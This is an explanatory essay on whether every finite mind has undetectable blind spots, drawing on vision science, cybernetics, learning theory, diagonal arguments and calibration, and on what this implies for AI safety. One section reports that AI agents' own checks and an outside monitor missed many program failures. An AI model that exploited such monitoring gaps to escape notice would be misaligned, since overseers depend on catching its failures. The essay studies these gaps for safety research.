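# Whether blind spots are inherent to any bounded intelligence, and what that implies for eliminating AI failure modes

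## What the claim says and how strong it can be

A blind spot is a set of cases that a system gets wrong without having any sign that something is wrong. Many philosophers, computer scientists and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) hold that every finite mind, evolved or engineered, has blind spots. Some of them conclude that work to keep AI systems from doing harm can make failures rarer but can never remove them all. How far they are right depends on which of several claims they mean, and these range from a weak one that is close to obvious to a strong one that would need a great deal of proof.

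### The gap in the eye

The term "blind spot" comes from anatomy. The optic nerve leaves the human eye through a small area at the back that has no cells to detect light. In the 1660s, the French scientist Edme Mariotte discovered that this leaves a hole in each eye's field of view, roughly 15 degrees to the outer side of the point a person is looking at. The hole is wide enough to fit a row of ten full moons, but hardly anyone notices it. With both eyes open, each eye covers the region that the other misses, and with one eye shut, the region seems to continue whatever surrounds it. Finding the hole takes a deliberate test. A person draws a cross on the left of a sheet of paper and a black disc on the right, closes the left eye, and keeps the right eye on the cross while slowly moving their head, about 40 centimetres from the paper, until the disc vanishes. The paper then seems blank where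 the disc was.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Filling in Versus Finding Out* (1992), rejected the common view that the brain "fills in" the gap. He argued that once the visual system has labelled a region as plaid, for example, the label covers the whole region, including the gap, so there is nothing left to paint. No part of the system has ever received information from the gap, so no part registers a loss when none arrives. The system lacks a "representation of absence". Dennett concluded that everyone with normal sight has a little anosognosia, the neurological term for a patient's unawareness of his or her own disability. Whether or not the brain fills in the gap, no signal marks it as a gap.

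People seem to trust what they see in the blind spot slightly more than what they see in plain view. In *Humans treat unreliable filled-in percepts as more real than veridical ones*, Ehinger, Häusser and colleagues (2017) showed 100 volunteers two striped patches, one on each side of a central mark, and asked them to pick the one with unbroken stripes. Some patches had a small inset of crosswise stripes in the middle. Special glasses let the researchers show each patch to only one eye, so that one patch could lie over that eye's blind spot, where an inset is invisible, while the other lay in plain view. When both looked unbroken, the sensible choice was the patch in plain view, because only the other one could be hiding an inset. Yet the volunteers were about 14% more likely to choose the patch over the blind spot. When asked instead for the patch with the inset, they tended to choose the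 one in plain view, so a simple preference for one part of the visual field cannot explain the result. The effect is modest, but it suggests, as Ehinger and colleagues point out, that the brain holds some information about which patch is unreliable, since otherwise there would be no preference, and that it does not use this information well when deciding.

### Errors, known gaps and blind spots

An error is any wrong answer. A known gap is a question that a system can tell it cannot answer. Most people, for example, can tell that they do not know the population of Bolivia. A blind spot produces a wrong answer with no warning that it is wrong. The same deficiency can move from one category to another. Someone who has watched Mariotte's disc vanish still sees no hole in the world, but now knows where the hole is and can turn their head, so the blind spot has become a known gap.

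Machine learning has its own version of the distinction. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs such as photographs into categories, commonly with a confidence score for each answer. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) separates "known unknowns", where the program errs with low confidence, from "unknown unknowns", where it errs with high confidence. Its example is a program that learns to tell cats from dogs using pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour alone separates the two groups perfectly, so the program may rely on it instead of on noses or whiskers. If it does, it will label a white dog "cat" with high confidence, and it will do the same for every other white dog, so it makes sense to speak of a set of cases.

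A person who looks at the picture sees the mistake at once. Lakkaraju and colleagues built a search method on this fact. They group pictures by similar features and similar confidence, ask a person for the true label of one picture from each group, then ask more often about the groups where mistakes have turned up. The method depends on mistakes clustering together and on features that can tell one cluster from another. They concede that without such features, no learning method would do better than blind search.

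Some people use the term more loosely. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) defines a blindspot as any coherent group of images on which a classifier does worse than it should, whether or not its confidence drops. Philosophers sometimes mean only that a mind is bad at something. Under these looser definitions, it is much easier to show that every mind has blind spots, but that conclusion would also be much less alarming.

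The claim covers every bounded intelligence, meaning any system that pursues goals or makes predictions with finite memory, data and computing time. This includes people, chess programs, language models and research teams. The claim excludes only idealised minds, such as a reasoner with unlimited time.

A failure mode is a repeatable way in which a system does something its makers or users did not want. A blind spot is one of several possible causes. *Agon* (2026), which describes a research system made up of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks in many steps), sorts the agents' failures by the ability that breaks down first. An agent may know what to do but do it badly, see the relevant information but draw the wrong conclusion, lack the persistence a long task needs, or be unable to realise that anything is wrong. Only in the last case is the lack of warning part of the failure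 itself. Safety techniques also have failure modes. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, define these as conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety, and they hold that every technique for alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) has some.

### Every mind, some problem

The claim that blind spots are inevitable may mean any of three things. The existence claim is that for every bounded mind there is at least one problem it fails on, possibly a different one for each mind. The shared-limit claim is that there is at least one problem on which every bounded mind fails. The practical claim is that the remaining blind spots always include some that cause serious failures in real use.

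The existence claim is easy to mistake for the shared-limit claim because the two sound alike in ordinary English. An example with three minds and three problems is enough to show that they differ.

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind A | wrong | right | right |
| Mind B | right | wrong | right |
| Mind C | right | right | wrong |

Every row contains a "wrong", so each mind fails somewhere. No column contains only "wrong", so there is no problem that all three minds fail on. If F(m, p) means that mind m fails on problem p, the existence claim is ∀m ∃p F(m, p) and the shared-limit claim is ∃p ∀m F(m, p). The shared-limit claim implies the existence claim. Inferring the reverse is a fallacy that logicians call a quantifier shift, like concluding that one woman is everyone's mother because everyone has a mother.

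In this table, a majority vote gets all three problems right, by two to one each time. But three minds voting together are also a bounded intelligence, just a larger one, so if the existence claim is true of all bounded minds, there is a fourth problem that the group gets wrong. The claim can be true at every size even if no single problem is permanently out of reach.

A car's odometer is a simple analogy. With five wheels, it rolls over from 99,999 to 00000 without warning. A sixth wheel fixes this but moves the fault to 1,000,000. Every odometer reads wrong at some distance, but one with enough wheels can read any given distance correctly. With twelve wheels, the fault occurs only at a distance no car will ever cover. The existence claim can therefore always be true of a device for which the practical claim is plainly false, so the practical claim needs a separate argument.

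The wording of *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) blurs two claims, that every system has some blind spot and that some blind spot is common to every system. The paper announces at least one theorem that no finite formal system (one with finitely many axioms and rules of inference) can produce on its own, namely the theorem asserting the existence of that system's blind spots. In the details, each system T has its own theorem, G_T, that T cannot originate, which leaves open whether another system can. The paper extends the result to economics, where every model would have some market failure that it cannot predict from within. Even if one grants the proof, another model may easily predict that failure, so the argument supports only the claim that every model has some blind spot.

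### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make a philosophical case for the general claim based on a definition of intelligence. They define it as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and the broader the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. They argue against what they call the linear model, in which AI climbs a single scale from narrow programs through human level to superintelligence. There are a great many possible goals and environments and no principled way to weight them, so any single score for overall intelligence is arbitrary, because a system that ranks high under one reasonable formula will rank lower under another that is equally reasonable.

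Chilson and Schwitzgebel infer from the same definition that no finite entity could succeed at all possible goals in all possible environments, which is the premise that matters for blind spots. Humans, for example, fail in the deep sea and interstellar space, cannot sense electrical fields in water, have a very small working memory and find abstract logic hard. Every intelligent system finds some tasks easy and others virtually impossible, depending on its structure and history. AI systems have a structure and history very unlike those of humans, so they should have an unfamiliar mix of strengths and weaknesses, being superhuman at one task and worse than a child at the next. This is the "strange intelligence" of the title, Chilson's idea, which Schwitzgebel had already described in a blog post, *Strange Intelligence, Strange Philosophy* (2023).

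Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a bizarre mistake, taken alone, does not prove low intelligence. Critics of image classifiers have cited adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that a system gets them wrong, as proof that the programs understand nothing. That inference is natural on the linear model, since a mistake no human would make seems to put the machine far below us. But people looking at an optical illusion go on seeing two equal lines as unequal, which would look ridiculous to a creature immune to the illusion, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test does not show that an AI system is competent at much beyond IQ tests.

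The argument about odd errors seems right, but the paper supports the claim about blind spots less than its vocabulary suggests. Most of its human examples are limits people know they have, such as being unable to recite a hundred digits of pi or breathe water. Optical illusions come much closer, because people are fully convinced of the wrong answer, but even then they can discover the error with a ruler. The premise that any bounded agent fails somewhere is also easy to establish. If two environments look identical up to the moment of choice and reward opposite choices, no agent following a fixed rule, however clever, succeeds in both. But an agent that knew the set-up would know it was guessing, so this failure need not be a blind spot. Showing that an agent fails somewhere without noticing takes a further argument, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel, whose subject is the measurement of intelligence,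 do not offer.

They also leave open whether the failures matter and whether anyone can find them. The definition doesn't require that anyone care about the goals a system cannot achieve. A system's strangeness can make its failures harder or easier to find. An unfamiliar mind is harder for people to understand, as the paper says, but a human can recognise on sight a mistake that no human would make.

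A popular version of the claim goes further. Raye writes in *Universal Limits on Intelligence* that superintelligence "just moves your blind spot". Drawing on results in logic, computation and physics, Raye argues that no intelligence can have a guaranteed outside view of its own failure modes, or rule out being systematically wrong in a way it cannot see. Pooling several superintelligences does not help, because all of them are still parts of the world they are reasoning about. But the lack of a guarantee does not show that a mistake exists, since a mind that cannot rule out a hidden error may still have none that matters.

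### The conclusion for safety and three ways to deny it

The safety argument runs as follows. An AI system is a bounded intelligence, and so are the people and programs that check it; if all of them keep some blind spots whatever anyone does, then safety work can only reduce failures to an irreducible core, the failures that would remain however much of that work people did. (Residual risk, the risk that remains after the available measures have been applied, is a different quantity and may be much larger.)

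Minai (2025), in *Position Paper*, similarly concludes that the alignment problem will never be completely solved, but for different reasons. He argues that human values are too vague to specify completely, that nobody can anticipate every situation an agent will meet, and that the autonomy and creativity that make a general agent useful also make it capable of harm.

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take on Alignment* argues that everything that works reliably works by lawful mechanisms, so nothing should be fundamentally incomprehensible, and understanding takes only time and mental work. If this is correct, it is a strong objection to the shared-limit claim but a much weaker one to the existence claim, because a mind with finite time always leaves some of that work undone.

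Others accept that some blind spots will remain but deny that they are dangerous. Minai partly agrees. He proposes aiming for "bounded alignment", behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, and would ask no more of an AI agent than people ask of well-behaved humans and trained animals. Eliezer Yudkowsky is far more pessimistic, but he doesn't demand perfection either. In his essay *AGI Ruin*, on the site of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he calls alignment "lethally difficult" because of what people are on course to manage in practice, not because it falls short of some ideal or provable standard. The obvious reply to Minai is that an AI system, unlike a trained animal, could be so powerful that a single failure leaves no chance of recovery, so "almost always" may not be good enough.

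The remaining option is to deny that the core stays hidden. *Removable Defects* (2026) discusses a protocol for AI agents built around the rule that an agent may lack abilities but must never be deficient "in noticing what it cannot" do. If designers could enforce this rule, every blind spot would become a known gap. But the rule is only a requirement, and the paper admits that the protocol's hubs cannot verify that an agent's detector lies outside the defect it is supposed to detect.

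Some evidence shows how far current agents are from meeting such a rule. In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), AI agents improved programs and also wrote checks meant to catch the programs' failures. The checks missed half or more of the failures in four domains. Detectors outside the programs missed far fewer of the same failures, and a simple detection rule was enough where the outcome was observable. So a failure that a system's own checks miss may be quite easy to catch from outside the system. But in AppWorld, a test environment of simulated apps, a general-purpose outside monitor still missed 61% of failures because it did not record the details affected by the changes that caused them. *Agon* describes a worse case, in which no agent in the loop can see the failure. Its designers want to leave such failures to a human scientist, which helps only if the scientist does not share the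 agents' blind spots.

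## How limited memory, data and computation produce errors

The simplest argument that every finite mind fails somewhere is a counting argument. A system with 10 bits of memory can be in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different states. Suppose it faces 2,000 situations that each need a different response, and its state determines its response. It can give at most 1,024 different responses, so it mishandles at least 976 of the situations. An eleventh bit would provide enough states for all 2,000 situations, but would only raise the limit to 2,048.

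Whether these errors are blind spots depends on how the system uses its states. When two situations put it into the same state, it cannot tell them apart, so it responds to both in the same way and with the same confidence. But it could reserve one state for "I cannot handle this". It would then get 1,023 situations right, one fewer than before, and decline the other 977, so every blind spot would become a known gap. To do this, whatever sorts situations into states must recognise the 977, which is hard if they look like familiar ones.

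The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that every situation needs a different response. If the only choice is between staying and fleeing, one bit is enough to store the right response to any one of the 2,000 situations.

### Ashby's law

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby applied the same kind of counting to control in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He described a game between a source of disturbances, D, and a regulator, R, played on a table with, say, nine rows and three columns. D picks a row, R sees the choice and picks a column, and the entry where they meet is the outcome. R's goal is to keep the number of different outcomes as low as possible. If no outcome appears twice in the same column, R has to use a different column each time it repeats an outcome. With three columns, R can produce the same outcome for at most three rows, so covering all nine rows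 takes at least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes.

Ashby called the number of distinguishable possibilities "variety" and usually measured it in bits. If V_D is the variety of the disturbances, V_R that of the regulator's responses and V_O that of the outcomes, his law of requisite variety is

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R

Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, a regulator with 128 possible responses (7 bits) facing 1,024 possible disturbances (10 bits) cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below eight (3 bits), however well it chooses. Ashby pointed out that no new device or discovery could overturn the law, because it is a fact about how entries can be arranged in a table.

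Ashby's law limits control, which is different from awareness. R sees every move D makes but may still have no reply. The outcomes R cannot prevent may also be harmless, since Ashby's regulator succeeds if outcomes stay within an acceptable range. A room that drifts among eight temperatures between 20 and 21 degrees, for example, is still comfortable.

The condition on the columns also matters. If each outcome can appear up to k times in a column, the minimum falls to V_D − V_R − log₂ k, so with k = 8 the 3 bits in the example disappear. The world then absorbs some of the disturbance by itself, as a tortoise's shell makes many different blows equally negligible. *The Law of Requisite Variety* (Heylighen and Joslyn, Principia Cybernetica Web, 2001) notes that people often cite a stronger version of the law, which says that a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it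 faces, and that this version is not true in general. Its counterexample is a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet can normally find food and escape poisons in quite a complex environment.

### Four sources of a learner's error

Most AI systems learn their responses from examples, and statisticians express a learner's expected error as the sum of four parts. A program might learn, for instance, to predict a house's sale price from its floor area.

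| Source of error | In the example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the world | Houses of the same size sell for different prices | Measuring something else as well, such as location |
| Approximation | The program can only draw straight lines, but the true relationship is a curve | A more flexible model |
| Estimation | The program has seen only 200 sales, which may not be typical | More data, and more varied data |
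| Optimisation | Training stops before the program finds the line that best fits those sales | More computing time |

Noise is the error that even the best possible rule would make with the same inputs. Approximation error is the extra error made by the best rule the program can represent. Estimation error arises when the program picks the rule that best fits the sample, but another rule it can represent would do better on new cases. Optimisation error arises when the program fails to find the rule that best fits the sample.

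More memory, data and computation help reduce every kind of error except noise, but *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that the other three kinds never reach zero in practice. In general, approximation error vanishes only for infinitely large models, and estimation error only with infinitely many independent samples. Optimisation error remains because computing time is limited and developers often stop training early on purpose. Maier and colleagues infer that any image classifier must misclassify some images.

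The division into four parts does not imply that conclusion. Developers usually train a classifier with a score that penalises doubt as well as mistakes, so a classifier that labelled every image correctly with 99% confidence would still have some error by that score. A program can also learn to play a small, closed game such as noughts and crosses perfectly. For large, open-ended problems the conclusion is very probably true, but the evidence for it is experience with such problems.

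Estimation error is the most likely of the four to produce blind spots. Maier and colleagues mention vision models that learn to associate foliage with insects, because most photographs of insects have leaves in the background, and then fail when an insect appears somewhere unusual. The program that told cats from dogs by colour had the same fault. Many different rules fit the training data equally well, and nothing in the data shows which will fail elsewhere. Adding a few hundred photographs of insects on kitchen tables might help, but adding a million more of insects on leaves would not.

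The same data can look random to one learner and structured to another. The digits of pi, for example, look random to anyone who does not recognise them, though a short program can produce them. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. A weak learner may treat as noise a pattern that a stronger one could predict, and its own error rate would not reveal the mistake.

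### No free lunch

The best-known theorem about the limits of learning is the no-free-lunch theorem, which the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert published in 1996. In its simplest form, it concerns a finite set of possible inputs, each with one of two labels. Every way of labelling all the inputs counts as one problem. A learner sees the correct labels of some inputs, but not all, and has to guess the rest. The theorem is that its error rate on the inputs it has not seen, averaged over all possible problems with equal weight, is exactly 1/2. In symbols,

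E_{f∼U}[L(A, f)] = 1/2 for every learning algorithm A,

where U is the uniform distribution over problems f, and L(A, f) is the share of unseen inputs that A labels wrongly.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with eight kinds of oatmeal, each hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. A learner has tasted six kinds and must predict whether each of the other two is tasty. Those two can be tasty or not in four combinations. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one combination, one right in two, and neither right in the last. Its average error is therefore one half, whether it expects past patterns to continue or to reverse.

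Wolpert illustrates the theorem with cross-validation, the standard practice of testing several methods on data held back from training and choosing the one that does best. The theorem implies that choosing the method that does worst on that data works equally well on average.

The No Free Lunch theorem depends entirely on averaging uniformly over all problems. Giving them equal weight is equivalent to setting every unseen label by a fair coin toss, which no amount of experience helps to predict. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that the theorem describes a universe in which learning is impossible, and that Wolpert has given no good reason to think of ours that way. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) replies to this kind of criticism that he uses the uniform distribution as a mathematical tool and never meant to recommend it. He adds that pointing out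 that the real world is not uniform doesn't show which algorithm suits it. An algorithm does well to the extent that it matches the problems it meets. Both sides accept that a learner working from data alone needs an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others, and that this bias will be wrong for some problems.

A weaker theorem, which needs no average, is that every learner working from data alone does badly on some problem that another learner does well on. Shane Legg proved something similar for programs that predict sequences. The proof is almost trivial, because for any problem there is a "learner" that ignores the data and always gives the answers that happen to be right for that problem. This theorem is the existence claim applied to learners. It doesn't support the shared-limit claim, because for each of these problems, some other learner does well. The scarce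 resource here is data, since a learner with unlimited memory and computing time would still have to guess about inputs it had never seen.

### Errors worth making

A mind may also make mistakes because avoiding them would take too much time or computation. In the 1950s, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued that people usually settle for an option that is good enough, because they lack the time and information to find the best one. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths turned this idea into a research method in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020). They ask which of the procedures a mind can run gives the greatest expected benefit, after a deduction for the time and computation it uses, and then compare that procedure with what people do.

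Suppose an assistant sorts messages by a quick rule that is right 95% of the time and takes no time to apply. A full check is always right but takes one minute, and correcting a wrongly sorted message takes ten. Using the quick rule takes an average of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 minutes per message, including corrections, which is half as long as checking. The assistant should therefore use the rule every time, even though it will systematically get the same 5% of messages wrong. If it had some warning of which messages these were, it could check only them, but without one, correcting the mistakes takes less time than preventing them.

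Lieder and Griffiths explain several familiar human biases this way. For example, people who estimate a quantity by starting from an initial figure tend to end up too close to it. On a resource-rational account, they stop adjusting when the extra accuracy would no longer justify the time and effort of further thought. Some researchers take such human trade-offs as a model for AI. An obvious weakness of the approach is that almost any mistake can look sensible if the theorist is free to choose how heavily time and effort count against accuracy.

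The best procedure also changes with the stakes. In the example, the quick rule stops being worthwhile once a mistake wastes more than 20 minutes. An assistant that learned the rule when mistakes were minor may keep using it after they become serious, since the rule includes no check for this change.

### Chaos and known limits

Some questions are out of reach because of how the world works, and more intelligence would do little to change that. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) introduces an investigation by the research group AI Impacts that looks for such limits on even an arbitrarily intelligent machine. The investigation mainly uses chaos theory, the study of systems in which small uncertainties grow exponentially.

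Heninger (2023) analyses a simplified pinball table, where a ball bounces without friction between three round discs. The discs have a radius R of 2 cm and stand L = 5 cm apart. Because the discs are curved, two balls that arrive on slightly different paths leave at different angles and drift further apart. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's path by at least 2L/R = 5. An uncertainty the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 10⁻¹⁰ × 5¹² metres, or 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disc, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next one. Quantum mechanics rules out aiming the ball much more precisely than to within the size of an atom.

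If δ is the initial uncertainty and Δ the largest uncertainty a forecaster can accept, the number of bounces that the forecaster can predict is about

n = log(Δ/δ) / log 5

So the horizon grows only with the logarithm of the precision. Measuring a thousand times more precisely buys about four more bounces.

But a forecaster can use the same formula to work out where the horizon lies and decline to predict beyond it, so the horizon is a known gap and not a blind spot. Forecasters can often still predict statistics beyond the horizon, such as how frequently the ball escapes within a given number of bounces, although Heninger and Johnson warn that in some chaotic systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably.

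A limit on prediction may also matter less than it seems to. Heninger notes that professional pinball players mostly avoid the chaotic part of the table by catching the ball on the flippers and aiming it at ramps that return it to them. AI Impacts also discusses an argument by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman that intelligence helps less with long-term goals, where detailed prediction fails and everyone relies on rules of thumb. Their evidence is that Swedish doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. This evidence is weak because people may choose leaders for other qualities.

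A known limit can still become a blind spot if the forecaster is wrong about where it lies. Meteorologists have long put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) challenges that figure. Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, to make its forecasts match the weather that had occurred in 2020. The average error at ten days fell by 86%, and the forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days. This required hindsight, and nobody yet knows how to find such starting conditions in real time. The same starting conditions reduced the error of another model, Pangu-Weather, by 21% at most, which suggests that some of the adjustments had compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

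A follow-up by Vonich and Hakim (2026), *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, supports that interpretation. This time they also adjusted GraphCast itself, and accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it improved both models' forecasts. The gap between the two models' average improvements shrank from 64% to 10%. The atmosphere may well be predictable for longer than two weeks, but an experiment that partly corrects the model can't easily show how much longer.

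A forecaster can also err in the other direction, by trusting forecasts for too long. Selz and Craig, whose study Eos' *AI Meets Its Match* describes, found that AI weather models fail to reproduce the "butterfly effect", the growth of tiny disturbances into large ones. A forecaster who relied on such a model to judge how quickly uncertainty grows could make this mistake. Ganguly (2025) argues more generally that an algorithmic agent cannot verify its own prediction horizon in every case. So a forecaster that can know the horizon of a pinball table may not be able to do so for every system.

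### Whether the lost distinctions matter

A finite system has to treat some different things alike, but it does not necessarily lose anything it needs. Ashby gives an example in which merging two letters loses no information. A source produces a string of the letters a, b, c and d, in which a is always followed by b or c, and d is always followed by a or another d. Someone who writes X for both a and d can still recover the original, because an X followed by another X must have been d, and an X followed by b or c must have been a. The string carries 0.92 bits of information per letter before and after the merger.

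Real data have a great deal of this kind of structure, and Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) use it to answer the no-free-lunch theorem in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that produces it, so a string with a pattern has low complexity. At most one in 512 strings of a given length can be shortened by ten bits or more, so a problem drawn uniformly at random almost certainly has no pattern to learn. Yet Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of standard image datasets, and of most of the tabular datasets they tried, far below the length that random labels would need.

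They also found that learners share this preference for simplicity. Networks designed for images learned to predict things like airline delays from tables of figures rearranged into pictures, even though these looked nothing like photographs. Language models favoured simple number sequences even before training. Wolpert objected that earlier arguments from simplicity assume a particular distribution of problems, which is true. But the compression results are evidence that the assumption fits many of the problems people care about, and that fit is enough for someone building a learner.

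This is a good reply to the idea that learners must do badly on average, but a much weaker one to the idea that they have blind spots, because a classifier can compress its labels extremely well and still misclassify every white dog. Goldblum and colleagues themselves distinguish between problems that a learner cannot learn and unusual or hostile inputs on which an otherwise successful model fails.

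The information a system can safely discard also depends on what people will ask of it. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on the limits of superintelligence, gives the example of a subway map, which is excellent for getting from Brooklyn to Queens but useless for finding the hills. The essay expects even a superintelligence to keep meeting questions that have no shortcut. It concedes, however, that the general theorems about such limits concern the worst case and do not rule out that every real case is tractable.

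A system can perform well on average and still fail badly in the worst case. Suppose the system with 1,024 states handles the 1,024 most common of its 2,000 situations, and these make up 99.99% of its encounters. It makes an average of one mistake in 10,000 encounters, but an opponent who can choose the situation can make it fail every time. Rare situations can also be the most serious ones, and a system trained only to keep its average error low will tend to use little of its memory on them. Its designers can correct for this by giving serious mistakes more weight in training, so that the system first drops the distinctions it can lose without harm, but they have to know in advance which mistakes would be serious.

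## For every predictor, a sequence it cannot predict

An opponent who can choose the situation can make any predictor fail every time, however much memory it has. Suppose a program guesses the next bit (0 or 1) of a growing sequence and sees the correct bit after each guess. The opponent has a copy of the program. At each step, the opponent runs the copy on the bits so far, notes the guess and makes the next bit the opposite. If p(x₁…xₙ) is the program's guess after n bits, the rule is

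xₙ₊₁ = 1 − p(x₁…xₙ)

The program gets every bit wrong. Another program could play the opponent, because the opponent only has to run the first program and flip its answer.

This is called a diagonal construction, after Georg Cantor's proof that no list can contain every infinite sequence of bits. Cantor took the first bit of the first sequence, the second bit of the second, and so on down the diagonal, and flipped each one. The resulting sequence differs from every sequence on the list.

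Take a predictor that guesses the last bit again, and guesses 0 at the start.

| Bits so far | Guess | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |

The simple alternating sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on defeats it. A slightly richer predictor, which repeats the bit from two places back and guesses 0 for the first two, gets only the first bit of that sequence wrong. But the same construction defeats the richer predictor with 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, and so on. A predictor that repeats the bit from four places back, guessing 0 for the first four, makes only two mistakes on that sequence, but the construction produces another sequence that defeats it too.

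Such a failure need not be a blind spot, because it can be detected. The program's designer could add an alarm that goes off after twenty straight mistakes. The program would still guess wrong, but its designer would know about the failure. Having the program reverse its guesses when the alarm goes off wouldn't help, because the opponent's copy would reverse them too.

### How complex a predictor has to be

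In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), the computer scientist Shane Legg worked out how complex a predictor must be to learn all simple sequences. He allowed predictors unlimited time, memory and data, and counted a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stops making mistakes on it. He measured both sequences and predictors by their Kolmogorov complexity, in bits.

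A program can generate the sequence that defeats a predictor p by running p and flipping its answers. The extra instructions take some fixed number of bits, c, so the sequence is at most c bits more complex than p. Suppose p learns every sequence of complexity up to n. The sequence that defeats p cannot be one of these, so its complexity is more than n, and the complexity of p must be more than n − c. A predictor that learns all sequences up to a high level of complexity must therefore be highly complex too.

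Legg also proved that a predictor of roughly that complexity is enough. It runs every program of up to n bits side by side and follows the first one, in a fixed order, whose output matches the sequence so far. Some of these programs get stuck and never produce the next bit, so the predictor must include a count of those that keep going, which takes about n bits. A simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences, though it cannot learn all the simple ones. For example, one that always guesses 0 will learn a sequence of a million random bits followed by zeros forever.

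Like the weaker version of the no-free-lunch theorem, these theorems support the existence claim but not the shared-limit claim, since a predictor that runs the program behind a sequence gets every bit right. However, no program can learn a sequence that no program can generate, because a program that made only finitely many mistakes on it could generate it once those mistakes were corrected. Fair coin tosses almost certainly produce such a sequence, but a forecaster can still say "50%" and be right about the odds, so this is another known gap.

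The sequences that require complex predictors are also extremely slow to compute. Legg describes one simple predictor that learns every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to generate, once n is large enough. To predict the next bit after n bits, it runs all programs of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. That covers practically any sequence a real computer could produce, but the predictor is far too slow to use. After 50 bits, its next prediction takes about 2¹⁰² steps, or 160,000 years on a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second. The diagonal construction still works against predictors with realistic time limits, because running a predictor and flipping its output takes almost no longer than running the predictor alone.

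Another of Legg's theorems limits what anyone can prove about very powerful predictors. For any consistent system of axioms that can express claims about which sequences a predictor learns, there is a threshold for n above which the system cannot prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, even though some predictors do. Legg puts the threshold at around n = 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms and programming language. To see why there is a limit, suppose such a proof existed for n = 1,000,000. A short program could search through all proofs until it found one, then run the predictor that the proof was about. The program needs only 20 bits to specify the number 1,000,000, plus some fixed instructions. It would therefore be a short description of a predictor that must have a complexity of about a million bits, which is a contradiction. The argument resembles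 Gregory Chaitin's proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

### Putnam's case against Carnap

In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam used a diagonal construction against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Carnap wanted a formula for the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis. As Sterkenburg (2016) recounts in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Putnam set two conditions for such a formula. It should eventually learn any pattern that a program could generate, giving the correct next observation a probability above one half from some point on. It should also be computable, so that people could use it. No formula can meet both conditions, because if the formula is computable, a program can use it to generate a sequence in which every observation is one that the formula gave a probability of one half or less. Putnam concluded that there could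 be no "cleverest possible" learning machine.

Carnap replied that he would consider only laws under which each observation depends on a fixed number of the observations just before it. That excludes Putnam's example, a law that the objects in prime-numbered positions are red, which Carnap thought no physicist would take seriously. Putnam had already argued in his original paper that scientists' existing methods could establish such a law if it were true, so an adequate account of those methods must allow for it. Carnap's restriction avoids the diagonal argument only by assuming something about the world that the data cannot guarantee.

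Putnam thought that scientists escape the problem by keeping a list of the hypotheses people have proposed and using the first one that fits all the data so far. If anyone ever proposes the true hypothesis, scientists will eventually settle on it. Sterkenburg calls this method the weak spot in Putnam's argument. The method depends on where the proposals come from. If a program supplies them, the program and the method together form another predictor, which also has a sequence it cannot predict.

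### Forecasters who are certain of themselves

Work on weather forecasting brought the diagonal argument closer to actual blind spots. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains on 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. A Bayesian forecaster starts with a probability for every possible course of events, called a prior, and updates it by the rules of probability as data come in. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Philip Dawid proved that every such forecaster gives zero probability to turning out badly calibrated.

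Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that this confidence is never safe, because for any prior one can describe weather that depends on the forecasts and makes them badly wrong. In Oakes's construction, the chance of rain is 80% when the forecast is 30%. Belot, in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013), gives a simpler version in which it snows exactly on the days when the forecast chance of snow is below 50%. The forecaster can look at its past errors, but Dawid noted that a Bayesian forecaster cannot correct future forecasts for past miscalibration without breaking the rules of probability that define the method. This is much closer to a blind spot than the program that is wrong a hundred times in a row, because the forecaster has ruled out the failure in advance.

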